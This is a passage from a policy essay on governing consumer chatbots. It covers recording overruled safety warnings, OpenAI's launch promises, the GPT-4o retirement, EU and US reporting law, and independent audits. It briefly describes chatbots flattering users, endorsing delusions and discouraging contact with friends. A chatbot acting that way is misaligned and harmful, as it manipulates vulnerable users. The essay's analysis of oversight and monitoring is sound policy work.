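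The head of safety shouldn't also be in charge of the product. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives a similar separation as an example, in which the executive who monitors risk has no responsibility for research or product development. The chief executive could still overrule the head of safety, but only in writing. If the deadline passes without a decision, any step that is easy to reverse should take effect automatically. This default would have made inaction harder at General Motors, where people agreed to plans in meetings and then did nothing.

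The company should save the old model and the relevant logs before changing anything, because a quick repair could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

A warning that somebody overrules should leave a record containing:

- the warning in the original words, with the date and model version
- the evidence available at the time
- the estimates of probability, cost and harm
- who overruled it and why
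- what new evidence would change the decision, and when someone will review it

Such records would let an auditor check people's judgement later. If managers overrule 200 warnings, believing each has a 2% chance of being true, about four should turn out to be true. If 20 do, the managers have been underestimating the danger. The code already expects companies to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, when that explanation would stop holding and how they decided to proceed, but it does not specifically require them to record an employee's objection.

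### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to start letting testers' impressions block a launch. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and might sometimes let volunteers try a model first. But it did not say who would decide, how strong testers' doubts had to be to block a launch, or whether anyone would record objections it overruled.

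Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI has kept this promise. The best evidence would be a launch that it stopped because testers were uneasy, but the public would never use that version, and the company would have little reason to announce it.

The models OpenAI released give only indirect evidence of whether it kept its promise. It released GPT-5.1 Instant despite signs of a slight decline on emotional reliance. That doesn't prove OpenAI broke the promise, because the live result was uncertain and the company had never said that every decline would block a launch. Publishing the figures was also an improvement on April 2025. To judge whether the promise was kept, an outsider would need to see which objections testers raised before each launch and what managers did about them.

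### The retirement of GPT-4o

Correcting a chatbot can hurt people who have become attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to shut down GPT-4o, which many users found warmer. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman said that paying customers could keep using it and that OpenAI would watch how many people did so before deciding when to retire it.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That would be about 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, or about 800,000 if the percentage referred to its 800 million weekly users. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Thousands of messages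 about the model filled the chat during a live podcast with Sam Altman.

A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve for the model as they would for a friend. She also thought a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills. The protests are good evidence that the loss was painful, but not that the model was good for its users, since patients dependent on tranquillisers also wanted to keep taking them.

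The basic rule can account for this grief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the model causes 100,000 people one unit of distress each, and that a serious mental health crisis counts as 1,000 units. Retiring the model is then worthwhile if it prevents more than 100 crises, or one for every 1,000 users. Someone who thinks the crises are rarer, or the grief deeper, could reasonably decide to keep the model.

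The way a company withdraws a model also affects how much harm the withdrawal causes. Some users tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. A copy might comfort them, but it could lack ChatGPT's safeguards, and nobody would be monitoring it. A company could reduce the harm by giving several months' notice, closing the model to new users first and offering support to the heaviest users. It could also ask some of them to join a study of how they cope afterwards.

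Delay made the correction harder. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was in general use for only a few days, so few people had time to grow attached to it, and many mocked it. GPT-4o as a whole had been available since May 2024, which gave people much longer to form an attachment. A company should therefore need less evidence to reverse a change in its first week than to remove a model people have relied on for companionship for a year.

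### What the law required in late 2026

Companies don't make all these decisions alone, but the legal duties are patchy. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a serious psychological disease as harm if it stops someone from doing important daily activities. A company has 15 days to report such harm and 10 days to report a death. It must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect an investigation into the cause.

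Ordinary chatbots are generally not high-risk systems under the Act. The European Union's July 2026 amendment also postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, this reporting duty applies to very little.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those that run popular chatbots, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Under the code of practice, signatories have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's "mental and/or physical" health. A reasonable suspicion that their model was responsible is enough to require a report.

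These deadlines begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If a support team treats a report like Allan Brooks's as an ordinary complaint, the people responsible for reporting incidents may never hear of it. The code partly addresses this by directing companies to watch news reports and social media and to tell users where to report incidents.

The code is weaker on harms that are small for each user but affect many. It lists public mental health as an example of a risk companies should consider, but not as one of the four they must always assess. One of those four is harmful manipulation, which the code defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour. A company could argue that a chatbot that flatters everyone is not doing so strategically, and so falls outside this definition.

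Another European law, the Digital Services Act, may fill part of this gap. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to receive that designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). It will have to commission independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and assess risks, including those to mental well-being, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

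California's law on companion chatbots, *CA SB243*, focuses on suicide and self-harm. It allows people injured by a violation to sue, and requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the law's definition of a companion chatbot as a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship, with several exemptions. The law does not name ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant, but ChatGPT could fit this description.

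The reports will include the number of times a chatbot referred someone to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Without the number of users, a rise in referrals could mean more crises, more users or a better detector. An earlier version of the California bill would have required regular outside audits and counts of suicidal thoughts, including those the chatbot had prompted, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law left out the audits.

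In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The inquiry concentrated on children and teenagers. Senators Scott and Gillibrand later raised the risks to older people, some of whom have dementia or depression, in their *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (2026). The FTC's inquiry is a single request for information and does not require companies to keep reporting harm.

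The FTC had still not published its findings in June 2026, according to MLex (2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he had limited the number of companies studied because he didn't want to describe an industry that had already changed. As factories became less dusty, asbestos researchers had the same problem. In September the agency began a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

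Chatbots sold as medical devices have their own system for reporting harm to patients. To avoid duplication, the AI Act's incident rules will require makers of high-risk medical devices to report only violations of fundamental rights. Psychological harm from a therapy device should therefore be reported through the medical device system.

| Rule | Psychological harm covered | General-purpose chatbots | Position in late 2026 |
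|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious psychological disease, in draft guidance | Mostly left out | Main rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Act, most capable models | Serious harm to mental health, under the code | Covered if they use such a model | Duty in force, code voluntary |
| Digital Services Act | Risks to mental well-being | ChatGPT | Duties due by January 2027 |
| California's companion chatbot law | Suicide and self-harm | Covered if they meet the definition | In force, first reports due from July 2027 |
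| FTC companion inquiry | Effects on children and teenagers | Only the seven companies chosen | Findings unpublished in June |
| Medical device rules | Harm to patients | Left out unless sold for a medical purpose | In force |

More laws are likely, but Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that nearly 100 state bills could create a confusing patchwork without protecting children. Ambrose opposes blanket bans and age checks, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This objection is reasonable for broad restrictions but weaker for monitoring, because monitoring is how harms are documented. Even so, if every state required a different report, companies would waste effort and the results would be hard to compare.

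### Self-monitoring or independent access?

Companies have good reasons to do most of the monitoring themselves. They already hold the conversations and can act within hours on what they find. Sharing private chats with outside organisations creates more places where the chats could leak. Outsiders also have their own interests. A campaign group may want alarming results, and a researcher may be working for people who are suing the company.

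The main argument for independent access is that companies otherwise choose which questions to study. A company can leave out the most important comparison, as happened in the lead industry's research. A chatbot company could count crisis referrals accurately but never check whether its heaviest users were losing sleep. It may also find a problem and do too little about it, as OpenAI allegedly did with the flags on Adam Raine's account.

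The code of practice says companies should normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and can usually delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 working days. This access lets evaluators test a chatbot but doesn't show them what happened to its users.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data held inside a company if the request is limited in scope. A researcher might ask how often each version of ChatGPT endorsed delusions in conversations with its heaviest users, without asking to read the conversations themselves.

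The AI Office has stronger powers. The European Union's July amendment put the office in charge of AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Its officials can inspect offices, copy data, demand explanations and order a company to keep records. But they can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which has few provisions on the everyday psychological effects of a general chatbot.

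The best arrangement is for companies to monitor continuously and for an independent auditor to check their work. The auditor could read a random sample of replies on the company's own secure computers, with names removed. If a company reported that 0.4% of its chatbot's replies discourage users from seeing friends, the auditor would expect to find about eight in a sample of 2,000. Finding 30 would show that something was wrong with the company's count, since chance would almost never produce so many.

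How quickly a decision must be made should help determine who makes it. A company should be able to limit a feature or roll back a version without asking anyone's permission, because a regulator would take too long. An outside body should be able to order a withdrawal when the company refuses, and to read the records of overruled warnings. The company may record fewer objections if it knows that a regulator will read them, so employees should also be able to warn the regulator directly.
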